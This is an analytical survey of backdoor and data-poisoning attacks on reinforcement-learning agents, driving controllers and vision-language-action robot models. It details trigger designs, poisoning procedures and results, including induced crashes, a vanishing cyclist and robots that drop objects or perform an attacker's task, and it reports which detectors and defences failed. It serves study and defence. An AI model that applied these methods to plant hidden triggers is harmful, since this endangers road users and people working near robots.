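| Game | Wins / losses without trigger | Wins / losses with trigger | Wins with trigger after fine-tuning |
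|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 73.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 20.8% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 83.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 34.4% | 22.5% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest drop was in the humanoid race, but the victim also lost less often there and 69% of games ended in a tie, so an attacker who wanted to win that race would have done better without the trigger.

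Wang and colleagues compared these results with games between two normal agents, neither of which showed the trigger. That comparison does not show how a normal agent would do against an opponent that stands still. The normal agent would probably win more races, because the opponent wastes time, and in that case the table understates the effect of the backdoor. In Sumo, however, a motionless opponent might lead to more ties whether or not the other agent has a backdoor.

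Longer triggers usually worked better. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger but only 5.0% after a 100-step one. A bent left arm also worked as a trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested a simple defence by training the victims further on 1,000 normal games. This fine-tuning raised the triggered win rate by 7 to 15 points in three games and lowered it by 5 in the humanoid race. Training for longer made almost no difference. Normal games rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the network responds to it. Two later defences, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, instead search for the moves that set off the backdoor.

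### Poisoning training from the other side of the game

Developers often train an agent against ready-made opponents that someone else supplies. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor, an attack in which the attacker only needs to supply such an opponent. The attacker cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or policy.

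The supplied opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it does the following:

1. It performs the trigger, which in most tests means doing nothing for four steps.
2. It watches the victim's next four actions. It cannot read them directly, so a small network infers them from changes on the screen, with an accuracy above 99.5%.
3. If the four actions match the attacker's target sequence, it starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.
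4. Once it has given away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing normally.

The target sequence was four moves down in Pong and four steps of doing nothing in the other two games. Suppose the victim loses one point by obeying the trigger and the opponent then gives away three. Ignoring discounting, the victim gains two points overall, so it correctly learns to obey. After deployment, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it and give nothing in return. As with Daze, every reward is genuine, but here the victim is rewarded for obeying the trigger rather than penalized for ignoring it.

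The ICML summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% loss of return with 3% of the data corrupted. The full results vary widely. In the table, success means that the victim carried out the whole target sequence after a trigger at a random time. The last three columns give the victim's average return when the opponent performed the trigger in 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps. All six agents trained with PPO. The convolutional networks received only the ten latest frames, while the LSTMs could also retain information from earlier ones.

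| Game and network | Success | Return at 0% | Return at 10% | Return at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Only the Boxing agent with an LSTM exceeded 90%. Its return fell by 84% when the trigger took up 30% of the opponent's steps, but by only 18% when it took up 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that LSTMs are more vulnerable because the victim's reward comes some time after it responds to the trigger, and a network with a longer memory can better connect the two.

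In the published procedure, the 3% is the probability that the opponent starts a trigger at each step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, and deliberate losing may follow, so the opponent behaves abnormally on more than 3% of steps.

An idle opponent does not harm an agent trained without the attack. One such Pong agent scored 18.9 normally and 19.4 when the trigger took up 30% of the opponent's steps, so the losses in the table come from the backdoor. Planting the backdoor can also lower normal performance. The convolutional Pong agent's normal return fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3% setting and to 12.2 at 5%. At 1% it was 18.8 and the trigger succeeded about as often as at 3%, so an attacker would have done better with 1%.

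Liu and colleagues also trained a network to choose the best moments for the trigger during the victim's training. The victim responded to the trigger with the target sequence more than 80% of the time in training, but only 12% to 26% of the time afterwards. The network had picked moments when the sequence did not harm the victim, so the victim never learned to carry it out when it was harmful.

A developer who inspects the supplied opponent might find the extra code it needs to track rewards and switch between behaviours. BackdooRL uses imitation to remove this kind of visible switch from the victim, but Liu and colleagues leave hiding the opponent's switch to future work. Training the victim further against normal opponents weakened the backdoor only a little. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the LSTM agent's trigger success from 83.2% to 69.5%.

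A supplied partner can also plant a backdoor. In a volleyball version of Pong with two players on each side, the partner punished the victim for ignoring the trigger instead of rewarding it for obeying. The trigger's success rate was 41.7%. When the trigger took up 30% of the partner's steps, the victim's return fell from 10.0 to 3.3. The return of an agent without the backdoor also fell, from 12.1 to 10.4, because an idle partner helps less.

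### One compromised member of a team

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents work towards one shared reward, and each usually sees only part of the environment. Two common training algorithms, VDN and QMIX, estimate the value of the team's joint action from separate values for each agent. VDN adds these values, while QMIX combines them more flexibly. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. Agents often learn to respond to their teammates' actions, so one agent's bad behaviour can affect the others even if nobody has tampered with them.

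In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) describe two attacks that preceded their own. MARNet puts a backdoor in every agent and uses an expert model to pick bad actions for them, so each agent that sees the trigger misbehaves at once. One4All puts a backdoor in a single agent, which takes a fixed action when a distance condition is met. Yu and colleagues argue that One4All ignores how agents influence one another, and that a team may be able to compensate for one member's mistakes.

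Their own attack also compromises a single agent, but trains it to mislead its teammates. The attacker starts with a trained team and retrains one member while the others stay fixed. The trigger is an enemy unit moving west, east, west and east again at set distances from the compromised agent. For the 20 steps after the trigger, the attacker replaces that agent's reward with an equal mix of two terms.

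The first is the reversed team reward, R_max + R_min − R, where R is the real reward and R_max and R_min are its highest and lowest possible values. The lead author's earlier attack on a cloud scheduler used a special case of this formula, 1 − r.

The second term rewards the agent for each teammate whose next action it changes. To calculate it, the attacker saves the state of the simulator, lets the agent take its normal action, and records what each teammate does next. The attacker then restores the saved state, has the agent take its new action instead, and compares the teammates' next actions with the recorded ones.

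Yu and colleagues tested the attack in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. On a map with eight marines, they reported 91.6% success against VDN and a 3.7% change in clean performance. Both figures are relative changes in win rate, so the success figure measures damage to the team rather than how often the agent takes a target action. The original team won 95.6% of its battles, which means the compromised team won about 92% without the trigger and about 8% with it.

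In one recorded battle, the compromised marine left the fight but stayed within sight of the others, and two of them moved to worse positions. The team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and all eight marines died.

Most of the attack's success comes from the reversed reward. Success was 79.1% with that term alone and 13.2% with the steering term alone, probably because a teammate that changes its action does not necessarily choose a worse one. Adding the steering term to the reversed reward raised success by 12.5 points, which is some evidence that misleading teammates matters. But losing one of its eight marines weakens a team anyway, so a fuller test would compare the attack with a marine that simply stops fighting.

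Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *BLAST*, keeping the steering term but replacing the reversed reward. They record many steps of play, find the one with the lowest team reward, and note what each agent observed just afterwards. The compromised agent then gets more reward the closer its teammates' observations come to those recorded ones.

On the eight-marine map, BLAST reduced VDN's win rate from 95.6% to 3.1%, a relative drop of about 97%. Across three maps, the relative drop was at least 95% for VDN and QMIX, and between 81% and 87% for MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. On a map with three marines, VDN and QMIX lost every triggered battle, but the attacker controlled a third of the team there.

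Fang and colleagues also tested BLAST in Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders. The trigger was an evader moving west, south, east and north in turn. In one recorded episode, the pursuers earned less reward during the attack, and most did not recover quickly after the backdoor switched itself off, probably because the compromised agent had drawn some of them out of position.

The compromised agent misbehaves after the trigger has ended, which may make the attack harder to detect. BIRD, a detector that looks for inputs that cause sudden drops in reward, caught only two of nine compromised agents.

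In one scenario in both papers, the attacker owns an agent and brings it into a shared system. This attacker may not need a hidden trigger, since they could tell the agent to misbehave. A backdoor is more useful if the other members test the agent before admitting it, or if the attacker loses control of it after deployment. In the other scenario, the attacker is a contractor who trains the agents for a client, and so clearly needs a hidden trigger.

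### When teammates do not see the trigger

An agent in a team may be facing the wrong way or be too far away to see a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) studies this problem in a different kind of attack, in which the attacker trains the whole team and plants backdoors in every member except one. That member's actions serve as the trigger, and it may start them once it receives an outside signal.

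Partial observability makes the backdoor harder to train as well as harder to trigger. If a teammate doesn't see the trigger, its observations look the same in normal and triggered games, but the attacker rewards opposite behaviour in each, so training for one interferes with training for the other. When Chen and colleagues applied BackdooRL to StarCraft teams, the teams still won normally but the trigger often failed to make them lose. A method based on Yang and colleagues' attack gave very unstable results.

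Their solution is to learn when a trigger will be noticed. They use two networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers. One is random and stays fixed, and the other learns to copy its outputs, but only on observations from normal games. The difference between their outputs is therefore small for familiar observations and tends to be large for unusual ones. A third network, the trigger policy, decides at each step whether the attacker's agent should perform the trigger. Its reward is

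(average difference over the teammates' next observations) − α · d,

where d is 1 if the agent performs the trigger and 0 if it does not, and α is the cost of a trigger. The trigger policy thus learns to use few triggers and to choose moments that have a large effect on what teammates see. When Chen and colleagues replaced the measured differences with random numbers, training became unstable.

They also ran a control in which the attacker's agent played alongside honest teammates. The table gives the average team return in games where that agent was allowed to perform the trigger. "MMM" is a map with a mixed team.

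| Map and attacker's unit | Honest team | Honest teammates, attacker's agent | Backdoored teammates, attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against three | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| Eight marines | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| MMM, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
| MMM, medical transport | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

Between 38% and 65% of the total loss, depending on the row, occurred even when the teammates had no backdoor, so the attacker's agent did much of the damage by itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that teammates without a backdoor react little to the trigger and keep trying to win. That may be true, but their team still does badly with a saboteur in it. The backdoors account for the rest of the loss, which brings the return almost to zero.

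The attack's success also depends on the attacker's role in the team. On the mixed map, the team has seven marines, two marauders and one medical transport. When the attacker controlled a marine, its triggers barely changed what the others observed, and the method did no better than BackdooRL, probably because one marine among seven is easy to overlook. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), a later journal paper on this kind of attack, also studies defences.

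### Co-Trojan: a backdoor in pieces

Some agents learn separately and then share their policies. A simple way to combine N policies is to average the probabilities they give to each action:

π(a | s) = (1/N) · (π₁(a | s) + … + π_N(a | s)).

If one malicious member of a team contributes a backdoored policy, the others might notice it and leave it out. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack called Co-Trojan, which divides the backdoor among several members.

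They illustrate the idea with a maze. A single attacker could train in a maze where an obstacle blocks the shortest path, then share a policy that takes a longer route, but agents who know the path is open would find that policy suspicious. So two attackers each train with half of the obstacle. Neither half closes the path, so both policies look nearly normal. An honest agent that learns from both behaves as if the whole obstacle were there and takes the longer route. This isn't quite a backdoor, because the honest agent takes the longer route all the time, without a trigger.

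The full method does use a trigger. Gao and colleagues find directions in which normal states hardly vary, divide these directions among the attackers, and give each attacker the part of the trigger that lies in its share. They prove that the averaged policy differs from the intended backdoored policy by at most 2LB, where L limits how sharply the policy can change between nearby states and B limits the size of triggered states.

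This guarantee is weak because it rules nothing out for a backdoor that switches the agent completely from one action to another. The difference between two policies in a given state, summed over all actions, is at most 2, so the bound is informative only if LB is below 1. A complete switch changes the policy by the full 2. If normal and triggered states are both no larger than B, they are at most 2B apart, so such a switch requires LB to be at least 1. The proof also averages only policies that carry a piece of the backdoor, whereas in a real group the honest members' policies would dilute the backdoor.

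In experiments on Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game, Co-Trojan agents scored far lower with the trigger than without it, and the drop was similar to TrojDRL's. The experiments did not test whether a defender could spot the shared policies. The claim that the pieces are harder to detect than a whole backdoor therefore rests mainly on the maze example and on the argument that each piece changes a policy less.

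## Physical triggers in driving and navigation policies

An attacker on a road or in a building has to trigger the backdoor by placing an object where the agent's sensors will pick it up, or by driving a car nearby. The resulting input varies, whereas an attacker who can edit the agent's input can make the trigger exactly the same every time. A printed patch, for example, fills more of the camera image as a robot approaches, its outline changes with the viewing angle, and its colours change with the light.

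*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes how a physical trigger could work in a driving system that labels every pixel of a camera image as something such as road, pavement or car. A sticker on the road might appear in only a few frames as the car approaches. The attacker can make the backdoor depend on where the sticker is, so that the sticker activates it only when placed on the back of a red car, for example.

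Attackers can prepare for such differences by varying the trigger during training, as in the Daze experiments with a foam shape. They can also use the movements of nearby cars as the trigger instead of an image.

### When the attacker controls only one sensor

Many robots and cars combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. A sticker changes the camera image but not the distances. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary camera triggers are weaker against object detectors that use both sensors. These detectors, which are only one part of a driving system, project each laser point onto the camera image and use the image features found there. Laser points are sparse, so the detector ignores most of the sticker's pixels. The points also land on different parts of the sticker in each scene, so the detector picks up a colourful pattern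 differently each time.

One trigger is a single-colour sticker placed on a part of a vehicle where many laser points land. It made detectors shrink the boxes they draw around vehicles or miss the vehicles entirely, and it worked more often than earlier camera triggers. Triggers aimed at the LiDAR itself have been much larger, such as an exercise ball 80 cm across on a car's roof.

### Causing traffic jams and crashes

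In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a controller that prevents traffic jams. On a crowded ring road, small differences between drivers' speeds can grow into waves of braking and accelerating, even with no obstacle. A single automated car can smooth out these waves by adjusting its own speed.

The simulation had 21 vehicles, one of them automated, on a 230-metre ring. The automated car observed its own speed and position and those of the car ahead, and chose an acceleration. It earned more reward when all the vehicles drove close to a desired speed and changed speed little. Without a backdoor, it removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

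The trigger was a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. An attacker driving the car ahead can produce this combination by slowing down. The researchers used models of traffic physics to find plausible combinations, then checked that these were not outliers in the normal data. Wang, Javed and colleagues, who developed BackdooRL, point out that the attack depends on well-established physics, which many other tasks lack.

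To plant the backdoor, the researchers recorded 80,000 ordinary states with the original controller's actions, added 800 triggered states with harmful accelerations (a poisoning rate of about 1%), and retrained the controller on the mixture. They did not need to forge rewards.

They tested two attacks:

- **Congestion.** The car ahead slowed slightly, and the automated car braked at 2.1 m/s², although the original controller would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later, a second trigger made it speed up again. The waves returned about 25 seconds after the first trigger, and some cars stopped completely.
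- **Crash.** The car ahead slowed to about 2.2 m/s while the automated car was 2.17 metres behind it at 3.99 m/s. The original controller braked hard in this situation. The backdoored controller accelerated and hit the car one second later. It did so in all 20 simulations, each with a different starting arrangement. The researchers call this an "insurance attack", because the driver behind usually gets the blame.

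The crash was minor. The automated car was travelling about 9 km/h faster than the car it hit, based on the recorded speeds and acceleration. On a two-lane ring, a similar crash blocked one lane and brought back the traffic waves in the other.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original. But this doesn't show how often the trigger would occur by chance on a real road. In the simulation, the automated car soon smoothed the traffic, and all the human drivers followed the same driving model. In real traffic, cars often brake suddenly at close range, which is also when accelerating is most dangerous.

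### A manoeuvre as the trigger

*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) used a longer pattern, similar to the one in the same lead author's attack on a cloud scheduler. The simulated car receives its own position, speed and heading, and those of six nearby vehicles. It can steer left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. In one version of the trigger, the attacker's car starts ahead in the next lane, cuts in while accelerating, stays briefly and then moves back while slowing down. Both the starting position and the manoeuvre have to match. Other simulated cars sometimes made similar moves from other positions without setting off the backdoor.

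After each appearance of the trigger in training, the attacker temporarily replaced the reward with one that favoured small gaps and crashes. Yu and Liu aimed to keep the forged rewards close to the real ones, but with their settings a crash earned at least 2.5, which is more than normal driving earned in a step. Checking for rewards outside the normal range might therefore catch the attack.

They tested three kinds of network: one with memory, one with an attention mechanism that weighs the importance of nearby vehicles, and one with both. The table gives the share of triggers after which the car crashed within a set time.

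| Scenario | Memory | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 39% | 4% | 100% |
| Highway, second trigger | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 79% | 31% | 98.5% |

The network with attention alone could not remember the manoeuvre, which explains its low figures. These figures also serve as a rough control, because Yu and Liu did not report how often a car trained without the backdoor crashed after the same manoeuvre. The low rates on the highway and the two-way road suggest that the manoeuvre was not dangerous in itself. The roundabout results are harder to interpret, because the attention-only car crashed in 36% of ordinary runs there.

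Both this study and *Stop-and-Go* tried to find triggered examples using spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods that look for examples that produce a distinct pattern of activity inside the network. Neither method could separate triggered examples from ordinary ones in either study.

### Making a cyclist disappear from the forecast

Some newer driving systems contain a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show next. A second network uses the world model's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source system of this kind by altering only the world model's training data.

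Each training example had four input frames and four for the world model to predict. In 5% of the examples, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the input frames and left the last four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such riders would vanish. They then trained the planning network on genuine driving paths, with the world model's weights fixed.

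The evaluation used edited clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. When the rider appeared in all four observed frames, the backdoored model left the rider out of its whole prediction in 92.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data. In 86.2% of cases, the backdoored model omitted the rider and the planner continued forward when it should have yielded. Both failures occurred in 12.5% of cases with the clean system. When the rider could be missing from some observed frames, the backdoored system's rate fell to 64.8%, so a rider who is briefly hidden might not trigger the backdoor.

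Other cyclists also triggered the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the full failure in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. This makes the attack more dangerous, since ordinary cyclists could set it off, but also easier to find. A tester who put various cyclists in front of the car might notice the failure without knowing the intended trigger.

The planned paths were never carried out, so the 86.2% is not a collision rate. A plan counted as unsafe if it ended more than a short distance ahead, so a plan to slow down without stopping could count as unsafe. In a moving car, the system would also receive new images and might correct its plan.

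Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked driving models that also take written instructions. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall with an instruction translated into another language, for example from English into Chinese. On the larger of two models, they report an average success rate of 90% and no false activations. The attacker has to control both inputs, although a passenger who normally speaks Chinese could unknowingly supply the Chinese instruction. An image generator added the graffiti to the images, so the results don't show whether real paint would work.

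### DGBA: printed patches for a real robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes DGBA, a diffusion-guided backdoor attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot's policy receives an 84×84-pixel colour image and 36 laser distance readings and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The attacker can put a patch on the floor but cannot change the laser readings.

The same patch will appear alongside many different readings. A policy that learned the backdoor from one fixed patch might respond only when the readings resemble those it saw with the patch in training. DGBA uses many different patches from a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it.

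Training takes place in a simulator:

1. The attacker trains a normal navigation policy.
2. The policy drives for 2,048 steps. The attacker estimates the advantage of the action taken at each step.
3. The attacker selects the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative.
4. The diffusion model generates a patch for each selected image, and the attacker pastes it onto the floor area. The attacker also varies the patch's brightness, contrast and size, and sometimes covers part of it.
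5. The policy trains normally on the unaltered data, and then learns to give the target command for the altered images. The target is to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.
6. The diffusion model learns to make patches that push the policy more strongly towards the target command.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for 200 rounds. The attacker then prints one patch and puts it on the robot's route.

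The researchers compared DGBA with three earlier attacks, using the same poisoning rate and variations in the patch's appearance for all four. They tested policies trained with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm. In the table, the first figure is the share of trials without the patch in which the real robot reached its goal without a collision. The second is the share of trials with the patch in which it carried out the target behaviour.

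| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / – | 93.4% / – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 34.5% | 82.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 57.0% | 88.2% / 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 21.3% | 87.9% / 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% / 83.5% | 90.7% / 76.3% |

SleeperNets reached 100% success in its own simulated tests, so success in simulation does not reliably predict success on this robot. In one recorded DGBA run, the robot drove straight into an obstacle even though its second sensor, a laser, had not been tampered with and still gave accurate readings.

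Each part of DGBA contributed to the PPO result. The attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 56.7% without the variations in appearance, and to 51.6% when the attacker chose steps at random. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of normal trials.

The evidence for these gains is stronger than the paper's explanations of them. The paper argues that random patches make the attack less sensitive to changes in the laser readings. Averaging over many patches reduces this sensitivity compared with a typical single patch, but not necessarily compared with the best one, and the attacker prints only one. A test on a robot with only a camera would show whether varied patches help because of the laser readings. The paper also says that steps with large advantages influence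 PPO's updates the most. However, DGBA trains the backdoor with a separate loss that does not use the advantage, so it is unclear why choosing these steps helps.

The attacker also needs more access than the paper states. In its threat model, the attacker can only insert triggers into a small part of the training data, but the published procedure updates the policy directly towards the target command. This requires control over the training process, which an outsourced trainer would have but someone who only supplied data would not.

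The diffusion model tunes its patches against the policy, so the patches may also work partly as adversarial examples. Showing them to the robot with the clean policy would have checked this, but the researchers report no such test. They also do not report the number of trials, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### From small robots to cars

The attacks on driving policies and planners described here were tested in traffic simulators or on edited recordings, not on production vehicles. The TurtleBot3 is a real robot, but it drove indoors at up to 0.22 m/s among stationary obstacles. Its camera took about 23 images a second, so it moved less than 1 cm between images. A car at 50 km/h would move about 60 cm, so a patch on the ground would be in view at a readable size for far less time. A car may also have an emergency braking system that does not depend on the backdoored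 network and could prevent a slow collision like the one in *Stop-and-Go*.

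## Backdoors in robot models that follow language instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. The wheeled robot that drove towards printed patches learned one navigation task from rewards, but a vision-language-action model can do many tasks and usually learns them by copying demonstrations. An attacker who can change some of those demonstrations can therefore teach the model a movement directly.

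### How these models learn

OpenVLA, an open-source model that many of these attacks target, joins vision encoders to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 970,000 real-world demonstrations. For a typical robot arm, an action is seven numbers: three changes in position, three in rotation and one setting for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and picks one interval at a time, much as a language model picks the next word. Other models, such as π0, output continuous movements, often several steps at once.

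To adapt the model to particular tasks, a developer fine-tunes it on new demonstrations, each consisting of an instruction, a series of images and the actions an expert took. Most of these studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 50 demonstrations per task. Researchers mainly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which contains longer tasks.

For OpenVLA, fine-tuning minimises the average of

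−log f(a | v, l),

where f(a | v, l) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated action a, given image v and instruction l. Models with continuous actions measure the error differently but also learn to match the demonstration. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the images or instructions of some demonstrations and replaces their actions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the new objective as the sum of two such losses, one for the clean demonstrations and one for the altered ones.

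The imitation loss doesn't measure whether an action is good, so the attacker has no later rewards to outweigh. The attacker's main difficulty is that clean demonstrations vastly outnumber the altered ones and show different actions in nearly identical scenes.

### Making the task fail

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting these backdoors, shows three attacks on a robot whose task is to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects. DropVLA makes its gripper open at the wrong moment. GoBA makes it pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead. The attacks give the attacker different amounts of control, from making the task fail in some way to choosing a different task.

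*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that needs no malicious demonstrations, but the attacker must control the training, which has two stages:

1. Train the part of the model that processes images. Keep its output for ordinary images close to the original model's, and push its output for triggered images as far away as possible.
2. Freeze that part and train the rest on clean demonstrations.

The first stage cut the similarity between the model's internal representations of clean and triggered images from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The rest of the model never learns to handle the unfamiliar representations, so its actions go wrong when the trigger appears. In the recorded runs, the arm started normally and drifted off course as its errors compounded. A poisoning rate means little here because the first stage pairs each training image with a triggered copy.

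The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Across the four LIBERO suites, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed 93% to 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The original models completed at least 93% with the same triggers in view, so the triggers themselves did little harm. The researchers found a similar drop in SpatialVLA, another open-source model, but did not test the attack on a real robot.

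They combined normal and triggered performance into one attack success rate:

(1 − S_trig / S′_trig) × S_clean / S′_clean, capped at 1,

where S is the backdoored model's task success and S′ is the original's. On LIBERO-10 with the pixel block, this gives (1 − 0/96.7) × 95.0/96.7 = 98.2%, although the robot failed every triggered trial. The same formula affects the defence tests. With image compression, added noise or further fine-tuning on other tasks, the reported rate fell as low as 71.2%. But the published figures match what the formula gives if the triggered robot still failed every time and only its normal performance changed. None of the three defences removed the backdoor.

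*BadVLA* also reports that ordinary data poisoning, which paired the trigger with random actions, left OpenVLA unable to do any task, with or without the trigger. The random actions were probably the problem, because later attacks worked by poisoning demonstrations with coherent movements.

DropVLA, originally called TabVLA, is one of those later attacks. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations and counted a trial as a success if the arm ended up stationary. In simulation, with a red dot in the image as the trigger, the attack succeeded in an average of 88% of trials across three models. On a real arm, with a blue cube as the trigger, it succeeded in only 20%.

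### Choosing how the task fails

In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the attacker choose which mistake the robot makes. The gripper can close too early, close at a set distance from the object, open too early, or release the object at a set distance from its destination. An owner might take any of these for ordinary errors. Each mistake has its own trigger, a harmless-sounding phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective," which makes the gripper close too early.

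The trigger phrase is present for the whole task, but the attacker changes only a few actions, such as actions 121 to 143 in one example. The clean and altered demonstrations agree everywhere else, so a model can copy almost everything correctly while ignoring the phrase. TrapVLA therefore adds a loss that compares the model's actions with and without the phrase at the same point in the task. The loss trains the difference between these actions to match the difference between the two demonstrations where the attacker changed them, and to stay close to zero elsewhere.

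Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, on LIBERO. They counted a triggered trial as a success if the gripper first closed or opened within 0.03 (probably metres) of the chosen displacement. Ordinary training on the altered demonstrations produced early opening in less than 2% of trials, while TrapVLA produced it in at least 95%. Across all four mistakes, TrapVLA succeeded in 87% to 99% of trials. Normal task success was 92% to 99%, about the same as for a clean model.

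The extra loss mattered much less on π0.5, a successor to π0. Ordinary training already succeeded in 80–100% of trials, and TrapVLA did only slightly better overall. TrapVLA also reduced normal success from 96–99% to 87–94%.

On a real ROKAE arm running π0.5, the triggers produced the chosen mistakes in 93% to 100% of trials. Without a trigger, the arm succeeded in 93% of trials with an eggplant and in all trials with a cup. Each figure comes from 30 trials of a simple pick-and-place task.

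The paper gives no single poisoning rate for its main tests. In a side test of ordinary training, Liu and colleagues tried five shares of backdoor data, rising from 10% to 90%. Success at early closing was 69%, 82%, 10%, 87% and 93%, respectively. They list only one random seed, so the drop to 10% may be chance.

Checking the instructions did not work as a defence. ONION, a method that deletes words that make a sentence less natural, found part of the trigger in only 4 of 148 triggered instructions at its default setting, and it altered 29 of 37 clean ones. OpenAI's Codex judged all 185 instructions to be clean, including the triggered ones, which is unsurprising because the trigger phrases are innocent and only the model's training gives them their effect. Rewording the phrases, for example by replacing "perspective" with "viewpoint", lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage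 points overall. A user could therefore trigger the backdoor by accident with similar wording.

### Making the robot do a different task

GoBA uses a physical object as the trigger and trains the robot to pursue the attacker's goal when the object is in view. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), once the robot is in use, the attacker only needs to put the object in front of the camera and doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

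*AttackVLA*, by Li and colleagues, introduces BackdoorVLA, an attack that replaces the full sequence of actions in 4% of demonstrations. The trigger combines an object in the scene with the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction. In simulation, the robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 75% of triggered trials with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Success rates on normal tasks were 88%, 61% and 76%, respectively. Another table in the paper reports 43% attack success on π0-fast at the same poisoning rate, so small differences between these figures mean little.

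The average was 82% on the Object suite but only 28% on LIBERO-10. On OpenVLA, altering 10% of demonstrations instead of 4% raised the LIBERO-10 figure from 19% to 49%, which suggests that 4% gave the attacker too few examples of the longer tasks.

Li and colleagues also trained two backdoored versions of π0-fast for a real Franka arm. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the trigger word, one version was meant to throw a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish can and the other to put it on a plate. On average, they succeeded in 50% of triggered trials. Normal task success was 60%.

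Adding noise to the images or scrambling parts of the instruction did not weaken the backdoor. Using a language model to screen instructions for triggers reduced the attack's success rate on OpenVLA only from 75% to 55%, even though the trigger was a conspicuous word. Adding a protective sentence to the start of each instruction stopped the attack completely, but it also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

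### Why a complete sequence is harder

An attacker who wants a robot to fail its task needs only one thing to go wrong, but one who wants it to complete a different task needs it to approach the right object, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it standing in the right place. If the robot succeeds at each of these five stages 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time. To complete all five 86% of the time, it must succeed at each stage about 97% of the time.

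The robot also chooses its next action from new images after every movement or group of movements. If an object slips in the gripper, the robot may face a scene that appears in none of the attacker's few demonstrations. The clean demonstrations, which make up nearly all of the data, still steer it towards the original task. Compounding errors, which help an attacker who only wants the original task to fail, therefore make it harder to get the robot to complete a different one.

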